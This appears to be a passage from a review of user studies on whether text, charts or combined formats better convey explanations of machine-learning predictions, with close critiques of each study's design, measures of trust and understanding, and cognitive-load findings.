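The participants were 99 members of the public, recruited through Prolific, and 69 medical students at British universities. All of them saw the SHAP chart, and half also saw the occlusion chart, while the other half saw the occlusion text. For each explanation, they read about one low-risk and one high-risk patient, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it.

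Both groups of participants rated occlusion higher than SHAP when the researchers pooled occlusion's text and chart formats. When the formats were separated, only the occlusion text outperformed the SHAP chart, so the researchers concluded that a preference for text probably explained the result. In an earlier version of the paper, however, the only evidence of higher trust among the medical students was for the occlusion chart over the SHAP chart.

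The instructions may have influenced these ratings. The SHAP instructions described each percentage as an "indicative importance only", while the occlusion instructions explained exactly how the risk would change. A reader might reasonably trust a number less if it comes with a disclaimer, whether it appears in a chart or a sentence.

The researchers also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant. On a new page, participants chose between four descriptions:

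- the change in predicted risk if the feature goes back to its baseline value (correct for occlusion)
- a representative importance, based on different combinations of the other features' values (correct for SHAP)
- the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature
- the average predicted risk for patients with that value of the feature.

Only the medical students reading occlusion explanations scored reliably above the 25% expected from guessing, even though the instructions on the previous page had given everyone nearly the same definition. Rago and colleagues suggest that the test may have been too hard, but they also see the scores as a reason to doubt that people understand feature attributions at all.

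The test was too harsh on SHAP. SHAP values divide up a patient's risk, apart from the small part that the baseline patient would have anyway, so the third description summarises them fairly. A participant who understood SHAP well could have picked it and got no credit. The researchers also pooled the scores for the occlusion chart and text, so the results don't show whether either format made the definition easier to recognise.

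### The missing SHAP text

The design has two kinds of content and two formats, but one combination is missing:

| | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | All participants | Nobody |
| Occlusion | Half the participants | The other half |

The occlusion text and occlusion chart differ only in format, while the occlusion chart and SHAP chart differ only in content. The occlusion text and SHAP chart differ in both format and content.

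Text format may not be the only reason that the occlusion text significantly beat the SHAP chart while the occlusion chart did not. If the average ratings of understanding were 6.0 for the SHAP chart, 6.5 for the occlusion chart and 7.0 for the occlusion text, changing the content from SHAP to occlusion and changing the format from chart to text would each add half a point. In a small study, the full-point difference between the SHAP chart and the text might be significant while neither half-point difference was. This would produce the reported pattern even though content and format mattered equally.

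The study also cannot show whether text would help people understand SHAP, which a hospital that already used SHAP charts would want to know. In the invented example, a SHAP text might score 6.5 if writing out the numbers always helps, or stay at 6.0 if it helps only when the numbers have a simple meaning.

Rago and colleagues left out the SHAP text because, they argue, SHAP values have no intuitive reading that fits in a sentence, and a simplified version would misrepresent the method and make the test unfair. But their SHAP chart was already a simplification that showed six numbers with a brief warning about how to interpret them. A list of the same numbers with the same warning would have been as faithful as the chart, though readers might have found it just as hard to interpret.

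### An attention check that tested chart reading

After each explanation, participants had to name the most important feature. The researchers intended this as a check that people were paying attention, but it turned out to be the most informative comparison of formats in the study. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Explanation | Public, high-risk patient | Public, low-risk patient | Students, high-risk patient | Students, low-risk patient |
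|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 80.8% | 45.5% | 92.8% | 69.6% |
| Occlusion chart | 85.1% | 57.4% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Occlusion text | 88.5% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 89.2% |

For low-risk patients, members of the public answered correctly far more often with the occlusion text than with the occlusion chart. The percentages correspond to 47 of 52 people with the text and 27 of 47 with the chart, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions contained occlusion values, so the difference in content between SHAP and occlusion can't explain the gap.

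Inattention is also a poor explanation, because the same people read the charts well when the patient was at high risk. Rago and colleagues suggest that the problem was how they drew the bars. All the low-risk charts used the same scale, and the bars were systematically shorter for SHAP than for occlusion, which may have made them hard to tell apart. SHAP bars should be shorter, because SHAP values divide up the risk, while occlusion values can count the same part of it several times.

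A chart drawn to a different scale might therefore have removed much of the difference. For high-risk patients, the public's scores with the occlusion text and chart differed by only 3.4 points. The result is good evidence that a list of numbers is easier to read than a chart with tiny bars, but it doesn't show that lists are generally easier to read than charts.

The short bars may also have affected the ratings. Half of each person's ratings of the SHAP chart concerned a low-risk patient, and anyone who couldn't tell which bar was longest had good reason to call the chart hard to understand. If so, people preferred text to the SHAP chart partly because the numbers were easier to read in text.

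Medical students had much less trouble. On the occlusion versions of low-risk cases, they did about as well with the chart as with the text. They may have been better at reading graphs, or they may have known which symptoms doctors worry about most, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Three techniques, each as a graphic and as text

In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) tested every combination of three explanation techniques (LIME feature attribution, anchor rules and counterfactuals) and two formats (graphics and bulleted text). A control group saw the AI's prediction with no explanation.

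The 280 participants came from Prolific. Half estimated people's risk of obesity from their habits and family history, and half estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Each task had seven groups of 20 people, one for each of the six kinds of explanation and one control group.

Each participant worked through four cases. They first made their own prediction, choosing from four levels, and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's prediction and the explanation, and ticked the features they thought the AI had used. Finally, they could change their prediction, and they rated their confidence again.

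All the graphics used bars, including those for rules. One rule predicted obesity for a person who had a family history of obesity, was aged 23 to 26 and did no physical activity. The first bar showed that family history alone gave the prediction 50% confidence. Adding age raised this to 71%, and adding inactivity raised it to 90%. The text version listed each condition and its effect as bullet points.

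Delaunay measured understanding by comparing the ticked features with those in the explanation:

Precision = ticked features that were in the explanation ÷ all ticked features

Recall = ticked features that were in the explanation ÷ all features in the explanation

If the explanation lists two features and a person ticks three, one of them correctly, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. Ticking every feature would give perfect recall but poor precision.

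The next table shows how strongly the technique and the format affected the main measures, using F values, which compare the differences between groups with the ordinary variation among people. Chance alone would produce a value around 1. An asterisk marks a significant effect.

| Measure | Obesity: technique | Obesity: format | Reoffending: technique | Reoffending: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
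| Precision | 31.42* | 0.05 | 16.24* | 0.13 |
| Recall | 6.37* | 2.85 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| Rated understanding of each prediction | 3.75* | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Change in confidence | 0.12 | 8.22* | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| Trust questionnaire | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Switching to the AI's prediction | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The explanation technique clearly affected precision. Median precision was 0.9 with rules in the obesity task and above 0.5 with feature attributions in both tasks. Counterfactuals did no better than the control group, at about 0.3.

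Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A counterfactual names only the features that would need to change, perhaps only one or two, and doesn't imply that the model ignored the rest. The scoring compared participants' answers with the explanation, so someone who ticked other features could have lost marks despite being right about the model. Delaunay acknowledges that people probably added features from their own ideas about obesity or crime, and suggests that what-if questions might suit counterfactuals better.

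Format had no effect on precision. In the obesity task, its effect on recall depended on the technique. People found more of the features when they read attributions or rules as text, but with counterfactuals they found more when they saw a graphic. The combination of technique and format also affected how often people switched to the AI's prediction. Each group had only 20 people, so these results are a weak basis for choosing a format for each technique.

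### Did graphics make people trust the AI?

Format had only one significant overall effect, which was on confidence. In the obesity task, people who saw a graphic became more confident when their first prediction had differed from the AI's. Delaunay interprets this as higher trust, and suspects that a graphic looks as if more effort went into it.

However, people rated their confidence in their own predictions. If someone predicts "healthy", the AI predicts "obese", and the person rejects the AI's answer but raises their confidence from 3 to 4, this counts as increased trust in the AI. The measure does have some connection with trust, since confidence tended to rise more among people who switched to the AI's answer, with a correlation of 0.49 in the obesity task. But scores on the questionnaire that measured trust directly showed no difference between formats.

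The confidence effect could also be a fluke. Delaunay tested the effect of format on nine measures, including completion time, satisfaction and a second rating of understanding, in each of two tasks. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests, and this was the only one. It passed a stricter threshold than usual (p < .01), but if the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result that strong about one time in six. The effect also did not appear in the reoffending task.

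### Charts in a recommender system

Ain and colleagues found a clearer preference for charts. Their 54 participants marked the course concepts they did not understand, then looked at both kinds of explanation for the videos the system recommended.

They gave the charts higher average ratings on all four measures, but only the differences in trust and satisfaction were significant:

| Measure | Text | Charts | p-value |
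|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | .378 |
| Transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | .426 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | .007 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | .014 |

The improvements were small. Trust rose by 0.36 on a scale that spans six points, and satisfaction by 0.20 on one that spans four. But 46 of the 54 participants chose the charts when asked which format they preferred. Many said charts were quicker to understand, and 17 praised the colours.

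Their opinions on trust were more mixed. Charts made 23 people trust the system more, and text did so for 11. Another 18 said the format made no difference because they cared about the information or the quality of the recommendations. Some who favoured text thought it left less to interpret, and one found written information more trustworthy simply because it was in words.

Ain and colleagues go further and conclude that charts produced more "appropriate trust", meaning trust in good recommendations but not in bad ones. Their data can't support this, because they measured trust in the system with a questionnaire and did not record whether people accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. The transparency rating measured only perceived understanding.

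The charts also had a design advantage. The researchers developed them from earlier work in which users helped identify what was worth displaying, while the text was only a translation of the finished charts. The chart version gave each concept its own colour and used that colour for matching key phrases in a video's description. The text version only put those phrases in bold.

The detailed explanations differed even more. The chart version showed all the key phrases in a word cloud, and pointing at one brought up five bars with its similarity scores. The text version listed the scores for every phrase at once, so a video with 20 key phrases would give the reader 100 percentages instead of five bars at a time. Most participants thought these detailed explanations were unnecessary, but the text version made the excess much more obvious.

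### Why the results disagree

The findings differ partly because the researchers meant different things by trust. Rago and colleagues asked how much people would trust the explanation, Ain and colleagues asked about trust in the whole system, and Delaunay relied mostly on people's confidence in their own predictions. A person might trust a precise written explanation more than a chart, yet be more willing to rely on a recommender that has colourful charts.

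The results conflict less on tasks with correct answers. Members of the public identified the most important feature more often with text when the patient's risk was low. In the obesity task, text helped people find the features in attributions and rules, but not in counterfactuals. The paper on cancer risk and the paper on learning videos both cite a 2021 experiment by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, in which lay people preferred visual explanations but did better with text. A learner's preference for charts therefore doesn't show that charts are easier to understand.

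The better format may also depend on the task. Joyce's explanation has six numbers about one patient, which a short list presents well. Someone choosing a video has to scan a page of recommendations and match each one to several concepts, and colour can save them a lot of reading. This fits Larkin and Simon's point that diagrams are useful because they reduce search. But nobody in these studies tested the same charts and texts on both kinds of task. The closest evidence is that an effect of graphics on confidence appeared in the obesity task but not in the reoffending task, and those tasks also differed in their participants, models and number of features.

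Design quality is a better-supported explanation. When the cancer charts had longer bars, the public read them almost as well as text. The recommender's text version lacked colours, which would have been easy to add. One participant who found the text too long suggested adding colours and visual elements, and the obesity study's texts already used colour to show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Giving both formats the same colours would show how much of the learners' preference was for charts rather than colour.

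Interactivity probably made the charts more enjoyable, but it can't be the whole explanation. Participants said the moving bars and coloured words made them want to explore, and 31 said the charts gave them a stronger sense of control. But the text version also responded to pointing and clicking, and some people felt more in control with it because they had to ask for details. The average ratings of control barely differed between the two versions. Testing a chart with the same colours but no movement would separate the pleasure of exploring a chart from the ease of reading it.

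## Does it help to combine text with charts?

Adding text to a chart usually helps people, but there is much less evidence that adding a chart to text helps, partly because several studies compare the combination only with a chart. The added text also tends to contain information that the chart lacks, so any gain may come mostly from that information rather than from having two formats.

### Early experiments

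In 2021, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert tested text, charts and a hybrid of the two as explanations for predictions of how long people would spend reading a news article. Lay people preferred the charts but did better with text. They understood the hybrid correctly more often than the chart, but the hybrid may have done well simply because it included the text.

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) tested text and charts alone and together in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*. They asked 375 people to rate the credibility of four online claims from 1 to 100, and counted a rating as right if it fell in the correct quarter of the scale, so guessing would score about 25%. The text explanation gave a system's verdict, such as "somewhat credible", the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average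 credibility of the sources. An audio version read the same text aloud, and a chart version showed the numbers as bars and a pie.

| Explanation | People | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no advice from the system | 80 | 34.1% |
| Chart | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Chart and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |
| Chart and audio | 57 | 55.3% |

Adding text to the chart raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding audio raised it by nearly 17. Adding the chart to the text raised it by only 2.4 points, and adding the chart to the audio lowered it by 0.3. Neither combination differed significantly from text or audio alone.

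The effect sizes show the same pattern. For claims in the more credible half, people given text gave ratings 0.55 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and therefore closer to the truth. The difference was 0.51 for chart and text, 0.68 for audio, and 0.60 for chart and audio.

Even the benefit of adding text to the chart may have come from the text's content. The chart showed all the numbers but not the verdict, which the text provided. The system was always right, so people could score well just by following it. Accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth, which suggests that many learned to do so.

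### A hybrid for people in pain

In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) studied an app that recommends ways of coping with chronic pain. Their 262 participants first saw either a text or a visual explanation of the recommendations, then a hybrid of the two. Of those who started with the visual explanation, 84% preferred the hybrid, compared with 74% of those who started with text.

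The two parts of the hybrid contained different information. The visual summarised what the app had picked up from a person's answers, such as signs of fear or frustration. The text explained why this mattered, for example that negative emotions can make pain feel worse. People may therefore have liked the hybrid because it gave them more information. Everyone also saw it second, when they already knew the app. The researchers did not test whether the hybrid improved understanding.

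Of the five ratings, only usefulness rose significantly, and even that is hard to reconcile with the paper's averages. On a scale from 0 to 100, usefulness rose by 1.6 points among people who scored low on enjoyment of hard thinking and fell by 3.9 points among those who scored high. A later journal article, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), also describes a study of 262 people but reports significant gains on all five ratings. If the two papers describe the same experiment, as seems likely, the preference for the hybrid is the only reliable result.

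### How a Bayesian network reaches a conclusion

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair test in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, because their text and visuals contained almost the same information. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on those that point to it. When a user enters an observation, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables.

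One network in the study is about Dermascare, an invented skin condition. Visiting Podunk Beach can cause it, and beach visitors are more likely to use a certain sunscreen, which also affects the condition. Dermascare can cause bruising and peeling skin, but a genetic mutation can cause peeling too.

Suppose a doctor learns that a patient used the sunscreen. In one version of the network, given everything else the doctor knows, this raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. The effect follows two paths. Using the sunscreen suggests that the patient went to the beach, which adds 32 points, while the sunscreen's direct effect subtracts 4 points.

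Peeling is harder to reason about because it has two possible causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people have Dermascare, 10% have the mutation, and the two are independent. Suppose also that each always causes peeling and nothing else does. Then 19 in every 100 people have peeling skin, and 10 of those 19 have Dermascare, so a patient with peeling skin has a 53% chance of having Dermascare. If the doctor then learns that the patient has the mutation, the probability drops back to 10%, because the mutation already accounts for the peeling.

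### Text, colour or both

The researchers added two kinds of explanation to the usual diagram. One was a text box that described each effect in words from a fixed scale, such as "slightly reduces" or "greatly increases". The other used matching colours on the diagram, with animations that traced each path arrow by arrow.

They randomly assigned 124 people from Prolific to text, colour, both or neither. Another 55 had dropped out, run out of time or failed a tutorial on Bayesian networks. The participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions of six types:

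| Question type | Questions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4 | Remembering or finding a fact in the background story |
| Control with reasoning | 9 | Working something out from the story, such as what a lack of bruising suggests about peeling |
| Finding | 11 | How much one observation changes the probability of the condition |
| Common effect | 7 | How an observation's effect depends on another one, such as what peeling would suggest if nobody knew about the mutation |
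| Path | 6 | How much each path contributes to an observation's effect |
| Path with reasoning | 3 | Using the paths to judge a new observation, such as that the patient ate an ice cream sold at the beach |

Explanations made no significant difference on either type of control question or on path questions that needed further reasoning. The researchers expected this for the control questions, because the answers did not depend on the explanations. Every kind of explanation helped on the other three types of question.

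The next table shows the factor by which each explanation multiplied the odds of a right answer, compared with the diagram alone. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For someone with a 50% chance of being right, multiplying the odds by 13.5 would raise that chance to 93%, and multiplying them by 5.6 would raise it to 85%.

| Question type | Text | Colour | Both |
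|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Common effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Path | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

The combination had the highest odds every time, but most of its leads could be due to chance. It clearly beat colour on finding questions (p = .007). Nyberg and colleagues also report that it significantly beat text on path questions, but their results table gives p = .075 for that comparison, which is above the usual threshold. The combination did not significantly beat both text and colour on any type of question. With only about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

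The one clear advantage of combining formats may be partly due to the wording of the questions. The answer options used phrases such as "greatly increases", which people could match directly to the text, while people with only colours had to translate a shade of green into those words. Adding text removed that step, so the result may reflect the wording of the questions more than the value of having two formats. The colour group had also scored lower on a test of spatial reasoning, although adjusting for this did not change the conclusions.

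Combining formats is more promising for path questions. The text states how strong each path is, and the colours show where it runs through the network, so each could plausibly make the other easier to follow. But everyone in the study, including the text group, saw the network diagram. The experiment therefore compared text beside a plain diagram with text beside a coloured and animated one, and cannot show how well text would work without a diagram.

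### Does the combination just take longer?

People given two formats have more to look at, and the extra time they spend could improve their scores regardless of which formats they see. Nyberg and colleagues found that scores were only weakly related to time, so time is unlikely to explain large differences in them. However, they published times only for all the groups together, so people given both formats may still have taken longer.

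*Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) offers some evidence from ordinary data charts. An UpSet plot shows how many items belong to each combination of several groups, for example how many films are both comedies and romances. Participants answered questions using a plot, a text description or both. Those with text alone took an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds, significantly longer than those with both formats or with the plot alone (2 minutes 3 seconds for the plot). People with both formats also answered more accurately than people with text alone.

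One participant said that checking the plot against the text took a little longer but gave more confidence in the answer. Presenting the same information in both formats gives a reader who misreads one a chance to notice the mistake. This check would not work if the text and the chart covered different things.

### Text written by a language model

Language models can now describe explanation charts in words, which makes it easy to add text to almost any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether such text helps. They showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each person saw every chart both with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, with the two conditions in random order.

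After each chart, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. Perceived understanding rose from 3.61 without text to 3.96 with it, and perceived trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. These average gains were 0.47 and 0.39 times the standard deviation of individual changes. Gains were larger among people who used explanation tools less often. An earlier trial with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, had similar results.

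The text included much information that was not in the chart. The researchers told the language model to describe what the AI was for, how to read the chart, what this example showed and how it helped users in practice. They also gave the model background on each system and asked it to include any improvements in accuracy from the original studies. The text for the circuit board therefore included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% without slowing them down.

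Someone who reads that has good reason to trust the system more, whether or not the chart makes any more sense. The circuit board was one of the two cases with the largest gains in both understanding and trust. Its heatmap was hard to understand without text, so the reading instructions may have helped too, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the extra facts. A group that got the text without the chart would have shown whether the combination mattered. Another group, given text that only restated the chart, would have shown how much the extra facts contributed.

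Reading time is a less likely explanation. The circuit board text has about 200 words, which would take most people most of a minute to read. But people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text helped them work out the chart faster, or many of them skimmed the text.

Truss and colleagues found that the rise in perceived trust was closely associated with the rise in perceived understanding, but they acknowledge that fluent text may create only an illusion of understanding. They did not measure whether people could answer questions about the model correctly, spot its mistakes or decide when to follow it. They recommend pairing charts with short text, and testing comprehension and reliance before using such text for high-stakes decisions.

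Those tests matter because text can influence people without informing them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) added narratives from a language model to an AI's predictions. The narratives did not meaningfully improve people's decisions, but they made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on text and charts, describes experiments in which the content of the accompanying text strongly affected the message people took from a chart.

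### Drawing written reasons as a graph

A designer can also turn text into a diagram with words inside it, instead of adding text to a chart. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that does this with a language model's reasons for an answer. The system breaks the reasons into short statements, puts them in boxes and joins them with lines whose colour and style distinguish support from objections. In a puzzle about when someone could have visited a park, for example, one box shows where the person was between 5 and 6 in the morning. Pointing at a box shows its full wording.

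The researchers compared these graphs with ordinary text that had headings and bullet points. The system produced both versions from the same set of statements, so the content matched closely, but people with the graph had to point at the boxes to see all of it. No group saw the graph and the text side by side.

The 204 participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. For each of 15 puzzles, they gave an answer, saw the language model's reasons, and could then change their answer. The reasons led to a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

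On the logic puzzles, the graph helped people catch mistakes. When the reasons were wrong, people with the graph accepted the wrong answer 14 percentage points less often and reached the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. People took about as long with the graph as with the text, so neither extra information nor extra time is likely to explain the benefit. The graph probably made the faulty step easier to find because it shows which statements each conclusion depends on.

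People did worse on the visual puzzles when they had the graph. They rejected the right answer more often (by 19 points) when the reasons were right, and found the right answer less often (by 23 points) when the reasons were wrong. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28 seconds instead of 37, so haste may partly explain the worse results.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The one that fits the results better is that a graph of statements about shapes makes people go back and forth between the words and the picture, and participants asked for the relevant shapes to be highlighted in the puzzle itself. The other is that the graph made flawed reasoning look more credible. But people with the graph did not accept wrong answers significantly more often on these puzzles, and their rejection of right answers suggests confusion more than credulity.

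These measures use only people's final answers, so differences in skill between the groups could explain some of the gaps. Random assignment makes that less likely, but comparing each person's first and final answers would have been a stricter test. The satisfaction ratings don't resolve this either, because on both kinds of puzzle people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions.

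## Does the format change mental workload?

Some explanations are much less work to use than others, but the largest differences come from studies where the explanations also contained different information. When researchers kept the information nearly the same, people using explanations of machine-learning systems reported similar workloads whatever the format. There is some evidence that format affects how long an explanation takes to read.

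### More to read, less to work out

Reading an explanation takes work, but it can save people the work of figuring something out themselves. In the invented loan example, the applicant can read the rule in a few seconds instead of trying one income after another to find the one the bank requires.

Cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991, concerns the match between the form of information and the task. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that when the match is poor, people must translate the information before they can reason with it, which takes effort. By this account, how hard a format is to use depends on the task.

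A total workload score can hide opposing effects. Suppose a long explanation raises mental demand by 12 points but lowers frustration by 12 because people stop failing. The raw NASA-TLX total stays the same. The separate scales would show this trade-off, but not one within a single scale. Reading and arithmetic both count as mental demand, so an explanation that adds reading and removes arithmetic may leave that rating unchanged.

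Physical measures such as eye tracking could help separate the two. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of labels on AI-assisted news, links larger pupils to more mental effort, longer pauses of the eye to difficulty at that spot, and more jumps between spots to searching and re-reading. A cluttered chart should therefore produce many jumps, while a clear chart that requires a hard calculation should produce long pauses.

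### Five explanations of a chest X-ray

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, found some of the largest differences in mental workload. Herm recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. The students judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five explanations of a neural network's decision. After each X-ray, they rated their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

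| What the explanation showed | Median effort | Right answers | Average seconds | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no explanation) | 6 | 49% | 72.6 | −0.34 |
| How the network works in general | 5 | 55% | 51.7 | −0.15 |
| What change to the image would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 49.8 | −0.11 |
| Similar images with similar results | 4 | 68% | 60.1 | −0.08 |
| Why the network did not give the other result | 3 | 81% | 38.9 | 0.23 |
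| Which part of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 34.5 | 0.34 |

Mental efficiency combines the other three measures, and a score above zero means that people did better than their effort would suggest.

Without an explanation, the students spent more than a minute per X-ray and did no better than chance. Marking the relevant part of the image cut that time by more than half, so it saved the students more work than reading the accompanying written description added.

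However, every explanation in the study was an altered image with a written description. The explanations differed in the information they gave, so the ranking compares their content. It doesn't show whether a designer should mark the important area on the image or describe it in a sentence.

The ranking is also based on few cases. Herm prepared two X-rays for each explanation, one infected and one healthy, and each student saw only one of the two. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but a slightly clearer X-ray could still have made one explanation look better.

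Herm also reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and right answers, and concludes that lower effort improves performance. The published p-value of .024 is what this correlation would give with only seven data points, which suggests that Herm compared the average success at each of the seven effort ratings. Such averages can correlate strongly with effort even when effort poorly predicts whether an individual answer is right. An explanation that points to the answer would also make the task easier and the answers better, without one causing the other.

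### Counting the pieces of a chart

An earlier study, *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020), tried to predict how much mental load a chart would impose before anyone read it. It used generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the values read from the curves. In a model of house prices, one curve might show how the price changes with the crime rate and another how it changes with the number of rooms.

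The researchers split each curve into visual chunks, the pieces between the points where it changes direction:

Chunks in a curve = turning points + 1

A curve that falls, rises and falls again has two turning points and therefore three chunks. A feature with a straight-line effect can have its own small graph or a single bar that shows the slope. The load of the whole chart is a weighted sum:

Load = chunks in curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

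To find the weights, Abdul and colleagues timed how long 305 people spent memorizing one of 27 versions of a chart. A straight-line graph had a weight of 1.83 relative to one chunk of a curve. The paper gives a weight of 0.686 for a bar, but this appears to be relative to a straight-line graph. The formula requires weights relative to a chunk of a curve, so the bar's weight should be about 1.25.

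An invented chart with a three-chunk curve for crime, a straight-line graph for tax and a bar for rooms has a load of 3 + 1.83 + 1.25 = 6.08. Redrawing tax as a bar lowers the load to 5.5 and keeps the same slope, so this is mostly a change of format. Replacing the crime curve with a bar as well lowers the load to 3.75, but this is a change of content because the reader no longer learns that the effect of crime changes direction.

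The timings give little support for counting turning points; the number of graphs predicts reading time more convincingly. In the researchers' full equation, people took longer when there were more curved graphs, but for a given number of curved graphs, more chunks went with shorter reading times. Chunks got a positive weight only because the researchers then merged the two effects, using the average of about 3.4 chunks per curved graph. They suggest that people take in several chunks at once.

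### Trading chunks for accuracy

COGAM is also a method for simplifying a chart. It tries many versions of the same additive model, dropping the least predictive features, straightening the curves that are already closest to a line, and smoothing the rest. Each version gets a load score and an accuracy score, which measures how well it predicts cases the researchers held back. A designer can then choose how much accuracy to give up for a simpler chart.

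On two of four data sets, some versions were about as accurate as the full set of curves and imposed about as little mental workload as a short list of bars. On another data set, every gain in accuracy came with a higher workload.

Abdul and colleagues then tested three explanations of house prices on 398 people: the full set of curves, a short list of bars, and a COGAM chart that mixed the two. Only about a fifth of those who tried the survey passed its chart-reading test, so the results come from people who were unusually good at reading charts.

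People read the bars and the mixed chart significantly faster than the full curves. They also remembered these two formats better, which the researchers tested by asking them to redraw the charts and then using the drawings to make predictions. But the three groups did not rate the effort differently. Their overall average was 5.77 out of 7, which may mean that all of the charts were hard to memorise. Each person also saw only one chart and had nothing to compare it with.

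The order reversed when people used the charts to answer questions about how much the price would change if a feature changed. With the chart back on the screen, they were most accurate with the full curves and least accurate with the bars. One participant complained that the multipliers left "a large portion of the math" to the reader. On a curve, people can look up the price effect at both values and subtract. The bars took less time to study but left more to work out afterwards, so measuring only reading time would have favored the chart that people used least accurately.

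The paper contradicts itself on which chart people found easiest to understand. One passage ranks the bars and the mixed chart as easier than the full curves, but others describe the bars as the hardest.

### Does it depend on who is reading?

People with a high need for cognition enjoy effortful thinking, so a demanding explanation might bother them less. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested this with 288 people, who each decided whether to approve eight loans. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four also saw an explanation: a SHAP bar chart, a rule, three similar applications, or three counterfactuals (altered versions of the application).

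Participants rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7. They also took a six-question test of need for cognition, and the researchers split them at the median score into a low group of 143 and a high group of 145.

The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or load (p = .47). The estimated difference in load was 0.08 points, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so a large difference is unlikely on this task. The paper labels this estimate as log-odds, but for a rating from 1 to 7 it should be in points. Dividing people at the median can put those with nearly identical scores in different groups, but the researchers also found no significant effect when they used the exact scores.

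Earlier studies found differences on simpler tasks, such as choosing ingredients for a low-carbohydrate meal. Cau and Spano suggest that judging a loan from 11 features was hard enough to hide such differences. Their main test also averaged across explanation types, so people who enjoy thinking could still find one format easier than another.

Other results from the study suggest that content affects workload. Participants rated decisions 0.41 points easier when the AI's confidence was high. But the high-confidence cases were different loans from the low-confidence ones, and may have been easier to judge.

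Counterfactuals lowered mental workload when the AI was right, although people found them harder to understand than the bar chart. The similar applications had no measurable effect on workload, even though they appeared in an almost identical table with the same highlighting of differing values. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating, but it suggests that explanations that look alike can differ in how much they reduce workload.

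### When the information stays the same

The egg study found no significant difference in workload between its chart, rules and text, and mental demand fell with all three. The COGAM timings suggest that format may still matter. Some people saw a straight-line effect as a small graph and others as a bar, and each bar added about two-thirds as much to the logarithm of reading time as each graph did. However, the two are not perfectly equivalent, since a graph also shows the feature's range, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

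In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had people play a cooking game with an AI partner that announced what it was about to do. The announcements appeared on the screen for 14 players, while 10 others heard the same words through the speakers. On scales from 1 to 7, the text group rated mental demand at 3.1 and effort at 3.7, while the audio group rated both at 3.2. None of the NASA-TLX scales differed significantly between the groups, but with so few players the study could reliably detect only very large differences.

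Several people in the text group also said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later rounds, so a low workload score may mean only that people ignored the explanation.

In the diabetes meal-planning task in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), ratings of the system's complexity rose significantly with text, from 5.11 to 5.78, but not with visuals, from 5.94 to 6.22. This doesn't show that text is more demanding than visuals, because a significant change in only one group doesn't establish a difference between formats, as with frustration in the egg study. Each group also had only 18 people, and the visual group gave higher ratings both before and after.

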